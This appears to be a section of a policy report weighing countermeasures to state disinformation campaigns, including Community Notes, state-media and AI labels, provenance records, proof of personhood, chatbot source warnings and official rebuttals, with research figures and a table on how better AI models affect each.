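Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, examined 40,078 posts on X. Once a note appeared, reposts were 46.1% lower than they would otherwise have been. Over a post's whole life, notes reduced reposts by only 11.6% and views by 5.5%. The two repost figures imply that about three-quarters of the sharing happened before the note appeared (0.116 ÷ 0.461 ≈ 0.25). ISD's *The Trust Consensus Paradox* found a median delay of more than 15 hours before a note appeared.

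Most false posts never get a note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that X's notes missed 93.1% of the false claims about the midterms that NewsGuard checked. If notes reach 7% of false posts and cut reposts of those by 11.6%, the total falls by

0.07 × 0.116 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If every false post got a note immediately, and early readers reacted to it as later readers do, the reduction would be about 46%. Speed and coverage therefore matter far more than the wording of the notes.

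Meta's Community Notes have a similar problem. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms. About a quarter concerned American politics, and many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Mündges (2026) reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that Meta has 1.4 million contributors. But they had produced only about 50,000 notes, partly because notes need agreement across the political divide. That rule also makes the notes harder for one side to abuse.

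A state could still try to manipulate Community Notes ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a small group of very active raters affects the system's stability. An operator with convincing personas on both sides of a political divide could have them rate notes the same way when it suited the campaign.

### Labels on state media and AI content

Labels on state media tell readers who owns an outlet. After Twitter dropped its labels in April 2023, NewsGuard reported that engagement with English-language posts from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets rose by 70% over three months. Twitter had also stopped limiting how widely it recommended these outlets, so removing the labels may explain only part of the rise. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022), Aslett, Guess and colleagues randomly assigned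 people to see reliability ratings for news sites in their feeds and search results. On average, the ratings hardly changed what people read and didn't reduce their false beliefs. Bateman and Jackson found that large labels that interrupt the reader work better than cautious, generic ones.

Platforms can label an outlet as state media only if they know who owns it, so these labels would have covered at most one in ten of the most active channels that the EEAS mapped in 2025.

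There is less evidence for AI labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), an experiment with 1,601 Americans, most people believed a label saying that AI had written a policy message, but the label did not make the message less persuasive. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release about a study of science posts, warns that labels may even make false posts more credible. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that the EU's AI Act requires people who publish some kinds of AI-generated content to disclose it. Covert operators will ignore this rule while honest advertisers follow it, so readers may start to assume that unlabelled material is genuine.

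### Provenance records and proof of personhood

A *provenance record* is a signed history attached to an image or video file. The camera or software records when and how it made the file, editing programs log their changes, and a cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered the file or its history since. Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed the main standard, C2PA. The record lets honest publishers prove where their own material came from, so it doesn't depend on recognising AI content.

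A screenshot loses the image's provenance record, and some platforms strip the record when a user uploads the file. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed social media posts with provenance information to 595 people in Britain and the United States. The information often made people trust deceptive images less, but when a record was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest images. A record also can't show that a scene is real. If an operator stages and films a scene at a polling station, the video can carry a valid record. Photographers in dangerous places need to be able to leave their names out of the record.

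*Proof of personhood* lets someone show a platform that they are a real and unique person without giving their name. A trusted issuer checks the person once and gives them a digital credential, which the platform uses to limit how many accounts each person can open. This would make it harder for one operator to run 1,000 personas, even if their posts were convincing.

Operators could respond by renting credentials from real people. At $20 each per month, 1,000 credentials would cost $20,000, about 3% of the monthly budget of "the Company", the St Petersburg network. A state could afford that, but any of the 1,000 people could reveal the operation.

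The privacy risk depends on the issuer. One company, World, verifies people by scanning their irises, and regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting scans in 2024. From 2007, South Korea used a cruder system that required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted. In 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of two Korean sites, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the rule down. A system without names would expose less, but it could still exclude people without identity documents or smartphones from online discussion. Making the proof optional and using it for particular purposes, such as rating notes, would be safer than requiring it for every post.

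### Support for reliable news

Bateman and Jackson write that there is strong evidence that the decline of local newspapers reduces civic knowledge and trust. By one count they cite, about a quarter of American newspapers closed between 2004 and 2020. When their review appeared, researchers had not directly tested whether funding local journalism reduces belief in disinformation. Governments can fund journalism without giving ministers control of coverage. New Jersey, for example, supports a non-profit that distributes grants to local projects.

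In a March 2024 field experiment with 3,395 WhatsApp and Instagram users in France and Germany, following news accounts helped people tell fact from fiction, according to UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?*. This supports making news easier to find, though the accounts belonged to outlets that were already established. Local reporting is also useful against state campaigns because it gives search engines and chatbots accurate information to cite about places that national outlets ignore.

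### Chatbots and search engines

Jessica Brandt argues in her Council on Foreign Relations article that chatbots should warn users when they find little reliable material, noting that many search engines already flag thin results. Google and Microsoft announced election safeguards in September 2026, weeks before their chatbots repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. A useful warning would include the claim's age and whether every page repeating it traces back to one account. Counting pages is not enough, because information laundering produces many pages from one source.

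Guo and colleagues tested whether instructions can help a model judge claims about events after its training. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same briefing on persuasion that people had read, and the gap between its ratings of true and false claims grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points. Telling it only to think about accuracy made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved with the full briefing. But when the briefing left out the reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false, Gemini rated true claims lower without rating false claims any lower.

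The models were imitating American survey respondents, not answering users' questions. AI had also written every false claim, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so the briefing may have worked partly by helping the models notice a difference in style. An operator could use the same knowledge to write more convincing falsehoods. When the researchers tried this, false claims became 0.26 points more believable to an unbriefed model, but briefing the model more than cancelled the gain.

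Filtering out known propaganda sites is simpler but less effective than it seems. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, blocking the Pravda sites would have removed the cited source from at most four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, though chatbots may also use pages they don't link to. A block list would probably have helped Copilot, which cited a fake news site from a network French investigators had already exposed.

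Filtering training data by website would miss even more, because only 12% of the Chinese documents that matched state-scripted text came from known government or news sites. Developers would have to search for the copied passages instead, and might then delete honest articles that quote them. Block lists can also include real outlets by mistake, so publishers need a way to appeal.

NewsGuard's comparison of chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025 is the closest thing to a before-and-after audit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one safeguard. A company could measure that effect by testing its chatbot on the same new claims on the same day, with the safeguard on and off.

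### Rapid rebuttals by officials

Bateman and Jackson suggest that national leaders' efforts to educate the public in advance may be the most potent tool of statecraft against foreign campaigns. Governments also respond to false stories once they appear. Audrey Tang, a former Taiwanese minister, has described a rule that responses should come within 20 minutes, in no more than 200 words and with two images.

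Taiwan's 2024 presidential election shows how preparation helps. When videos alleging rigged counting spread, the election commission rejected the claims, and citizens could check for themselves because officials there count paper ballots by hand in public. Both losing candidates conceded that night. Nobody can say how much the rebuttals contributed, because the public count and the concessions also gave people reason to accept the result.

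Germany faced a similar attack before its federal election in February 2025. Videos appeared to show ballots in Leipzig that left out the far-right AfD, and someone in Hamburg shredding ballots cast for the party. Officials in both cities called the videos fake, and two days before the vote the interior ministry linked them to Storm-1516. These statements gave journalists and chatbots an authoritative source to cite. Nobody has reliably measured how many voters saw or believed the rebuttals.

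A rebuttal can also introduce a false story to people who would otherwise never have heard of it, and the campaign's contractors may report the official response as a success. Officials can limit this by answering only stories that are already spreading and by saying how few people have seen them. They must also get the facts right, since the State Department's mistaken denial about the *Patriot* in 1986 helped the Soviet campaign.

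### When caution becomes distrust

The most common side effect of teaching people to doubt false claims is that they also doubt true ones. Guo and colleagues cite an evaluation in which fact-checks and media-literacy tips both had this effect. They also cite research showing that people already doubt true news more than they believe false news.

Making people slightly more doubtful can do more harm than good, because most of what they see isn't propaganda. Suppose a Facebook user sees 250 posts a day, three of them false. If a lesson leads the user to reject one more false post, but also 1% of the other 247, the user rejects about 2.5 true posts for each additional false one. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, but believing that an election was rigged may do more damage than doubting a few ordinary news stories.

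Better teaching can reduce unwarranted scepticism of true claims. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups. The Bihar students became slightly more sceptical of true stories at first, but this effect had disappeared four months later. Trials should therefore test people on true claims as well as false ones.

### What better models would change

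AI labels are the only measure here that depends on knowing whether a model made something.

| Measure | Likely effect of better models |
|---|---|
| AI labels | Lose most of their value against covert operators, who won't declare their material and will be harder to detect |
| Prebunking | Loses some value, because models can avoid crude tricks |
| Media-literacy lessons | Keep their value if they teach people to check sources, but not if they teach them to look for clumsy writing or odd-looking hands |
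| Fact-checks and notes | Faster to draft, but fake raters become harder to exclude |
| State-media labels | Little change, since they depend on who owns the outlet |
| Provenance records | Little change, since they depend on signatures and not on appearance |
| Proof of personhood | More useful, as convincing personas become cheaper |
| Reliable news | More useful, as chatbots need accurate pages to cite |
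| Thin-source warnings | Improve, because models can trace claims back faster |
| Official rebuttals | Faster to prepare, but easier to impersonate |

Officials can reduce the risk of impersonation by publishing on web addresses that voters already know and by digitally signing their videos. They need to set this up before a campaign, because voters who first hear of the official channel during a crisis have no reason to trust it more than a fake one.
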